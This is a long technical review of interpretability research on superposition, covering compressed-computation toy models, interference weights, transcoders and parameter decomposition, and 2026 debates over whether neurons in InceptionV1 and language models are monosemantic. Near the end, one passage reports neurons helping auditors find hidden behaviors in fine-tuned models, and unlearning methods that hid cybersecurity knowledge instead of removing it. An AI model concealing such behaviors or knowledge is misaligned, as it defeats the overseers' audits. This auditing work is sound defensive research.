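In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. A network that didn't share neurons between functions could compute 50 of them perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had an average error of about 0.06.

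Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to an accident of the design. The network stored the 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. These directions overlapped slightly, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. To get the right outputs, the neurons had to cancel this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs. The task was therefore equivalent to learning

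y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without the mixing. Increasing the mixing improved the loss up to a point, and the neurons mostly used directions from among the 50 most important directions of M. The advantage apparently came from the linear mixing, not from computing extra ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the solution, and a network they built from M alone did not match the trained one.

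Heimersheim, one of the critics, later helped find a version that does seem to compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and trained the network on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily than squaring does. For two features, errors of 0 and 1 have a total squared error of 1, about the same as two errors of 0.7. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.48, so spreading the error across both features gives a much lower loss.

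With squared error, the network again computed half of the functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best solution without shared neurons. Each feature activated five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 features. To test this code, the researchers moved the activations of one feature onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the second feature then had the largest output.

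The solution resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, but it computes continuous values and has only one layer. Its outputs are consistently too small, which limits interference. The researchers found similar results with every exponent above 2 that they tried. Whether neurons share computation can therefore depend on the loss as well as on sparsity, and language models are trained on neither of these losses.

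### Signs of error correction in language models

If a language model computes in superposition over many layers, it should suppress small errors while remaining sensitive to real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating activation vectors in an early layer and measuring the effect near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect. They then measured how far a vector had to rotate toward each of two candidate feature directions, or toward a mixture of both, before the effect became large.

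An exponent summarizes the results. It is 2 if the model responds to mixtures as it does to single directions, and higher if mixtures need a stronger push. For directions that separated concepts such as gender or wealth, the exponent averaged 2.42 in Gemma-2-9B, and five other models gave similar results. The most active SAE latents averaged 2.28, while random directions and PCA directions were close to 2.

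The difference is consistent but small. With an exponent of 2.42, an equal mixture needs a push only about 6 percent stronger than a single direction. In a toy network that removes noise from known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4, which means a push about 12 to 15 percent stronger. The exponent fell toward 2 as the researchers rotated the test directions away from the true features, so candidate directions that don't quite match the true features could explain the lower values in language models. But the models might also be robust for reasons unrelated to superposition, for example by pulling unusual activations back toward the range that real text produces.

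### Interference weights

Overlapping directions also complicate the connections between features. Suppose we know all the feature directions in two layers and use the network's weights to calculate how strongly each feature in the first affects each feature in the second. Some of these connections may exist only because directions overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls them interference weights.

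The pentagon from the storage experiments is a simple example. The network's task is to copy five features, so ideally each input affects only its own output. But no two of the five directions are perpendicular, so of the 25 connections between inputs and outputs, five copy the features and the other 20 cause interference.

Olah and colleagues trained larger versions with 100 features and 20 dimensions. When they trained two networks from different random starting points, the useful connections were strong in both, but the interference weights were unrelated. The one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues had shown a similar pattern in the connections between its latents and output tokens, which suggests that real language models have interference weights too.

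In these networks, most of the useful connections could be found by looking for large weights. But in a more realistic network, where each output depended on several inputs, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues consider two more principled definitions of the difference. One compares the actual weights with those the network would have if it had room for every feature. The other removes each connection and checks whether the loss increases.

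Both require too much computation for large models. Two layers with ten million features each have 100 trillion possible connections to test. Measures that need less computation, such as a connection's average effect on real inputs, looked promising in the toy model.

This problem makes it harder to read a model's general rules from its weights. A connection from "dog" to "tax law" might be part of what the model has learned or a side effect of crowding. Olah and colleagues think safety researchers can probably ignore interference weights, but are not fully convinced. These weights still affect the model's output, and they may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail.

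### Replacing the computation with latents

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network computed them. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP's output from its input, using many latents, only a few of which are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

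A crosscoder, like the one Gurnee and colleagues used to study character counts, rebuilds the activation vectors of several layers from one shared set of latents. If a feature stays in the residual stream for ten layers, the crosscoder can represent it with one latent instead of ten.

Attribution graphs use transcoders to trace how a model arrives at its output on one prompt. Researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders, add each transcoder's error back as a fixed term, and hold the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. The direct effect of one latent on another is then a simple product. If latent a has the value zₐ and the decoder direction dₐ, and a later latent b has the encoder weights e_b, the contribution through the residual stream is

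zₐ · (e_b·dₐ)

If latent a has a value of 3 and its direction has a dot product of 0.4 with b's weights, it adds 1.2 to b's weighted sum. A latent that is inactive on this prompt adds nothing, however much its direction overlaps with b's weights. If 100 latents are active in each of two layers, at most 10,000 of the 100 trillion possible connections matter. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. Active latents can still interfere with one another, and a graph for one prompt does not show how latents interact in general.

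Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights instead of imitating their effects:

| Method | What it replaces | What researchers check | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | An MLP | Whether its output matches the MLP's, and how much the prediction loss rises | The difference between the two outputs, and all of attention |
| Crosscoder | The activation vectors of several layers | How well it rebuilds each layer | The reconstruction errors, and how the layers compute their features |
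| Attribution graph | The MLPs, on one prompt | Whether suppressing a latent's direction in the original model has the predicted effects | The fixed error terms, and why the attention patterns are as they are |
| Parameter decomposition | The weights, with a sum of components | Whether the output stays the same without the components judged unimportant | Any change in the output after their removal |

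A transcoder can also predict an MLP's output accurately while computing it differently. Matching the output therefore does not prove that the transcoder's latents correspond to steps in the original computation, so researchers need to test the graph's predictions on the original model.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition splits a network's trained weights into components that add up exactly to those weights, and each input should need only a few of them. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, and built the compressed computation network to test it. In the next version, stochastic parameter decomposition, a small auxiliary network estimates how important each component is for a given input. Training then randomly weakens or removes the components rated unimportant and penalizes any change in the output.

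Removing components at random can fail to show that an output depends on them. Suppose a method labels 100 components as unimportant, although half of them each add 0.1 to an output and the other half each subtract 0.1. Removing all of them changes nothing, and removing each with a probability of one half typically changes the output by about 0.5. But removing only the 50 that add to the output lowers it by 5.

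VPD, a 2026 method from researchers at the company Goodfire, therefore also searches for the most damaging removals during training. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), the earlier method lacked this adversarial test and a loss term that encourages simpler computation. VPD decomposes a whole language model, whereas earlier work had mostly decomposed toy models or parts of larger ones.

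Even a decomposition that passes these tests assumes that the weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. Olah and colleagues doubt that this always holds in superposition. Suppose two features share one dimension in opposite directions and the next layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, but if each feature had its own component with a weight of 2, the sum would be 4. We could call the shared weight one component that doubles whatever is in that dimension. This is less natural when features overlap only partly, because their mechanisms then share some weights and need different values for others.

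## Whether superposition explains the neurons of trained networks

Researchers first proposed superposition to explain a few neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped find those neurons, argued that the explanation was wrong. Toy models cannot settle the dispute because they show only what training can produce under chosen conditions.

### A car detector among dog neurons

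In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 recognizes cars. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars by combining three neurons from the layer before, which respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. In the next layer, the car detector's output goes to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so a failure to tell them apart could not explain why these later neurons respond to both.

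Olah and colleagues concluded that the network needed fewer neurons because cars and dogs shared some of them. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, so a later layer could distinguish them by the pattern of activity. Suppose a dog activates four dog neurons at strength 1, and a car activates only the first two, also at strength 1. A later neuron that adds the first two and subtracts the other two gets 0 for the dog and 2 for the car.

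The same paper described the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. To check whether the neuron was detecting something the two have in common, the researchers generated images that activate it as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the researchers ruled out a subtle shared property.

### Word pairs in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues looked for similar mixtures in language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect properties using only a few neurons. If a probe that uses one neuron detects a property as well as one that uses many, the property may have its own neuron. If the probe needs several neurons that all respond to other things too, the property is spread over them.

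In the early layers, they found the second pattern for fixed expressions such as "social security". Each neuron that responded to this pair of words also responded to unrelated ones, but a combination of neurons picked out the pair well. The neurons in these layers also tended to have large input weights and negative biases, which the toy models use to suppress interference. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as the language of a text.

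This is more direct evidence about language models than the car circuit is, but a successful probe shows only that someone could read the expression from several neurons, and the model may not do so. The study also judged neurons mainly by their inputs, and inputs that look unrelated can have the same effect on the output, as with the neuron that promotes the word "John".

### Scaling laws and adversarial examples

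Shi and colleagues list two other phenomena that researchers have tried to explain with superposition. One is that language models improve at a predictable rate as they grow. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu and colleagues studied a version of the toy storage model. If the model stores all its features in m dimensions, the squared overlap between two typical directions is about 1/m, so doubling m roughly halves the error from interference. This holds for many distributions of feature frequencies. If the model instead stores only the most common features, the loss depends on how frequent the ignored ones are.

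In the open language models tested, loss falls at close to the rate of 1/m, where m is the width of the residual stream, and the vectors for output tokens overlap about as much as the superposition theory of scaling predicts. This result supports superposition in the residual stream but provides little evidence about MLP neurons. Other theories of scaling also predict smooth improvement.

The other phenomenon is adversarial examples. Suppose a readout for one feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others. An attacker who changes all 50 by only 0.05, each in the harmful direction, shifts the readout by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks when superposition appeared. In 2025, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition in their toy models changed robustness, and that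 training for robustness reduced superposition. They also found signs that training for robustness reduced superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier.

This evidence is indirect too. A linear classifier can have adversarial examples without superposition, because many tiny changes to its input can add up to a large change in its output. Training for robustness also changes which properties of an image a network relies on, so it could reduce superposition and vulnerability for separate reasons.

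### Sharing by accident

Lecomte and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023) that unrelated features can end up on the same neuron by chance, even when there are neurons to spare, so a neuron with unrelated functions does not necessarily result from crowding.

In these small autoencoders, every feature starts with slightly more weight on one neuron than on the others because the initial weights are random. Pressure toward sparse activity then strengthens the largest weight and shrinks the rest. If two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron, and those weights have opposite signs, the ReLU at the output removes the interference between the features, so training doesn't push them onto different neurons.

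The number of such collisions follows from the calculation behind the birthday problem. If n features each land on one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

n(n − 1) / (2m)

With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features would be expected to share a neuron, and about half of those pairs would have opposite signs. The layer would need about 500,000 neurons to bring the expected number of shared pairs below one.

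Lecomte and colleagues did not measure how common this is in large networks. But their result makes a neuron like the cat-and-car one weaker evidence of superposition, because unrelated features can share a neuron by chance as well as because of crowding.

### Cammarata rereads the evidence

Cammarata now thinks the car circuit was misread. When he looked at it again, he found no later neurons that recover the car from the combination of dog neurons. In the example with four dog neurons, such a neuron would add the first two and subtract the others. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition. He has never seen another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

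This objection is good because saving neurons only helps if the network can use what it has stored. The formal definition of superposition, however, requires only that some readout can recover the features, so the dog neurons could still meet it if a probe can find the car. They would then be an example of overlapping information, but not evidence that the network stores features this way for later use.

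Cammarata also now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, which contradicts the 2020 conclusion. Images of V shapes that belong to neither can test the two explanations, because each predicts a different response.

InceptionV1's last layer had been another reason for pessimism, since Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons there. Cammarata blames architectural problems that overloaded the later layers and weak tools that made them look worse. He retrained the network with improvements to the architecture that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

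The retrained network is strong evidence against the claim that crowding made the original neurons unreadable. If a network of this size had to mix unrelated features to fit them in, the retrained one should have had to as well. Cammarata also trained networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds.

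The last layer of an image classifier is an easy case, however. InceptionV1's has 1,024 neurons for 1,000 image classes, or about one per class. The smaller networks are a better test because they have fewer neurons. Language models have to distinguish far more things than any of these networks, and clean neurons in an image classifier don't show how language models do it.

### Neurons that grow offshoots

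Some neurons still respond to several things. Cammarata explains most of them by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". When he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed its least readable neurons, he found that they had also expanded to neighboring concepts.

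The three explanations make different predictions about what shares a neuron and what happens in a larger network:

| Explanation | What shares a neuron | Effect of more neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Features that rarely occur together, which may be unrelated | Less need to share |
| Chance | Any features whose largest initial weights coincide | Fewer collisions, but some remain |
| Recursive generalization | Things linked by the neuron's history | Broad neurons divide into more specific ones |

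The first and last rows are harder to tell apart than they look. Prieto and colleagues found in their word experiments that related words had similar directions because interference between them was useful, so finding related things on one neuron does not rule out superposition. Whether two concepts are related is also a matter of judgment. A determined reader can find a link between many pairs of concepts, while someone who sees only the final neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. Watching that neuron develop during training makes the link much more convincing. For neurons whose history nobody has checked, a useful control would be to mix up concepts from different neurons and count how often raters still find a connection.

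Cammarata gives preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B. Its gated neurons can activate positively or negatively, and he calls each sign a pole. About 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7 percent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

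The percentages depend on how many of the weaker activations one includes. A neuron for Donald Trump responds most strongly to Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with him. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seem unrelated but occur just before the word "boat". The analysis tool missed this connection because it analysed only earlier words. Cammarata warns against treating any single score as precise.

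These estimates cannot be compared directly with the older finding that GPT-4's explanations worked well for only 1.7 percent of GPT-2's neurons, because the model, the tools and the standard for success are all different. Counting poles instead of neurons can also hide superposition. In the smallest toy model, two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A neuron that worked this way would be in superposition, but it would count as two poles with one clear job each. If 90 percent of poles have one main job, the layer could still hold up to nearly twice as many features as neurons.

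### The first reactions

The essay spread quickly, and some readers called it one of the most important AI publications of the year. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, also reports three objections:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and did not think it made the underlying problems easier.
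- Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put researchers' understanding of the best models at less than 0.01 percent of what goes on inside them, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but not a significant change to the big picture of interpretability.

Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the good news has limits and is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

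Hilton's figure is compatible with the estimate of 90 percent because the two measure different things. We can learn from a dictionary of neurons that one responds to the Titanic without knowing what the model does with that information, or how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Potts's objection was fair when he made it, since the evidence on language models then consisted of preliminary audits. Within six weeks, several groups published more systematic tests.

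### How many neurons matter

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the companion study on November 10, 2026. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such models, the neurons of a layer form groups called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to a few experts.

The researchers first set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token, which raised prediction loss by 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest positive and negative activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If these are the activations that matter, a description of a neuron can ignore most of its weaker ones.

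The 2.9 percent increase in loss looks larger when expressed as computation. By the rough conversion used earlier for SAEs, it is equivalent to training the model with 1.029⁻²⁰, or about 56 percent, of the computation. This suggests that the weak activations contain more than noise.

They also matter for the question of superposition. In the toy networks that computed absolute values, many neurons seemed to serve a single feature when judged only by their strongest activations, but they also contributed to other features. The test by Tigges and colleagues limits how much can depend on such sharing but does not rule it out.

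Researchers at Transluce had already reported in November 2025 that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Their paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traces a model's subject-verb agreement to about 100 neurons, which are enough to control it. When the model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, small sets of neurons carry out the step from city to state, and steering them changes the answer. SAEs were supposed to provide a sparser description than the neurons do, so this result removes one reason for training an SAE on MLP neurons.

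### Grouping a neuron's behavior into modes

In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024), Foote decided how many functions a neuron in GPT-2 Small has by comparing the reasons why it fires. For each text that activates the neuron strongly, the method multiplies the vector that enters the MLP by the neuron's weights, entry by entry, and then groups texts with similar results. For example, if two texts produce the vectors (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2), a neuron with weights (1, 1, 1) receives a weighted sum of 2 from both. The texts belong to different groups because the sum comes from different entries.

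Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation in each context and which later neurons use its output. They then group contexts with similar circuits into modes, which can reveal a common function across texts that look dissimilar.

Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. The rest had only a few modes that mattered. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. These results support Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, but they do not explain the exceptions. A rare mode could come from superposition, chance or a forgotten step in the neuron's development.

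To check whether the neurons' functions can be put into words, research agents ran experiments on them and wrote descriptions. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to decide whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- **Simulation.** Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. Putting back strong activations that the judge had guessed from the description repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired.
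- **Writing.** The judge wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the weakest of the three because it has the same problem with false alarms as the automated test of SAE latents. Simulation is much harder to pass with a vague description, because the guesses must be right for individual tokens and have the right effect on the model.

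All of this depends on which texts are used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objected that a method for understanding AI systems should above all predict behavior in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes tests on random words, jailbreaks, system prompts and puzzles whose rules the model must work out from the prompt, but contains no experiments. The concern is still reasonable, because earlier researchers had found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset, and a rare second mode may hardly appear in ordinary text.

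### Larger models use more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 28, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed each model's loss to rise by up to 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token.

In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose steeply:

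| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The 7.8 percent reported by Tigges and colleagues covers only the neurons in the chosen experts. They left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. If we count its neurons too, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12 percent of them was enough to reach the same loss.

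Expert neurons may look selective partly because the router sends them similar tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked highly selective when inneratom-ai measured them only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet tested this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

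These results are not evidence for superposition, despite the post's title, because a larger model might notice more properties of each token and have a separate neuron for each. A falling share of active neurons is also ambiguous, since sparsity makes superposition worthwhile. The study does undermine the hope that readable neurons make a model easy to understand. A person would have to read 286,000 descriptions to account for one token in the largest Gemma model. A narrow behavior may require far fewer, as the 100 neurons for subject-verb agreement show. The planned second part will test Cammarata's estimate of 90 percent directly.

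### What neurons write

A neuron in an MLP affects the rest of the model only by adding a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, therefore judged neurons by these output vectors. They interpreted the vectors with a tool called the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

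Shone and Dunlap addressed three objections to neurons as a unit of analysis. The first is that a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. The second is that representations seem to change from layer to layer. They found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The third is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They did usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

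The third result helps distinguish composition from superposition. The network that recognized athletes by their names used superposition, because each neuron could respond to an arbitrary subset of people and only the combination of neurons identified a person. If the neurons behind a fact about an athlete instead represent things like basketball, Chicago and the 1990s, the model is using composition, combining meaningful parts that we can understand separately.

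*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes a similar structure in groups of neurons. Related features, such as the days of the week, share a core set of neurons, and each feature also has its own neurons, which promote or suppress more specific concepts. This resembles Thorpe's semi-local code, with some neurons for "weekday" and others for "Monday". An analyst who studied only one neuron from the core set would not learn which day the model was representing, so combinations still matter even when individual neurons are easy to interpret.

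The evidence on outputs is also limited, because two inputs that lead to the same output vector may still be different features. A later layer can combine that vector with other information and treat the two cases differently, so a neuron with one output can have several roles. Tigges and colleagues' modes are better suited to finding these roles because the modes include the neurons that receive the output.

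In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful without further training. They chose neurons by their descriptions, the texts that activate them and their outputs. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. As steering vectors, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

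Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning seems to reuse functions that neurons already had, so comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model can show what changed. In another case study, most of the methods for removing dangerous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it instead. These are practical reasons to study neurons, whatever makes the remaining ones polysemantic.

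### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors gives four reasons to expect something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. These reasons apply only to models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need compression anywhere.

First, superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. If the feature values read from the residual stream are already slightly wrong, neurons that each help compute several features add further errors, and both kinds of error carry into later layers.

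Second, the need for compression is much greater in the stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons writing to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, which is 112 neurons per dimension. Figures from inneratom-ai show that the stream needs compression even for the neurons used on a single token. Gemma 3 27B needs 286,000 neurons for one token, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. After two layers, more of these neurons have written to the stream than it has dimensions (5,376).

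Third, Linsefors thinks that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than it saves. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, for example, every second layer only corrects errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found small signs of error correction in language models, but these don't show how much of it the models do, and the models may need it only for noise in the stream.

Her last reason is that VPD, the parameter decomposition method, found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the neurons jointly computed more features than there are neurons, we might expect more active components than neurons. But VPD favors simple decompositions, and one component can serve several features that share a dimension, so a small number of components does not rule out a larger number of features.

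Superposition could in theory explain the neurons of trained networks, though Linsefors doubts that it does. Small networks have learned to compute in superposition under the right conditions, and Gurnee and colleagues found mixtures of unrelated word pairs in the early layers of language models. Fixed expressions are very numerous and individually rare, so sharing neurons should help most with them. Early layers are therefore the best place to look for a counterexample to her view.

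### Which claims conflict

Researchers disagree about the original image examples, specifically whether later neurons in InceptionV1 recover the car from the dog neurons and whether the cat-and-car neuron responds to a shared shape. Others can check both questions because the network is published. Cammarata's account of the car circuit is stronger for now, because he looked for the later neurons that the earlier explanation requires and did not find them.

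The results on language models conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Tigges and colleagues and inneratom-ai agree that models depend on a minority of their neurons for each token, but disagree on whether that is enough to call a network clean. Gurnee and colleagues' findings on early-layer neurons are harder to reconcile with Cammarata's estimate, but the studies used different models and standards. Mixtures could also be common in a few layers even if the average is 90 percent.

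A network can have both clean neurons and a crowded residual stream, and clean neurons make a crowded stream more likely. If each of Llama's 458,752 neurons wrote its own concept, the stream would have to hold over 100 concepts for each of its 4,096 dimensions. The neurons may well write fewer concepts, since many can promote the same word, but the concepts' directions could all be perpendicular only if there were 4,096 or fewer. Cammarata's results therefore give no reason to abandon SAEs or other methods for the stream, which has no neurons to read. They do weaken the case for training SAEs on MLP neurons, which are already sparse and largely readable.

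Readable neurons do not rule out superposition in a layer either. Ten neurons with clear meanings can carry further features in their combinations, much as Thorpe's four neurons can tell 16 objects apart. Labeling more neurons will not reveal such features. To find them, researchers would have to repeat Cammarata's check of the car circuit on many circuits in language models, looking for neurons in later layers that respond to a combination whose meaning does not follow from its parts.
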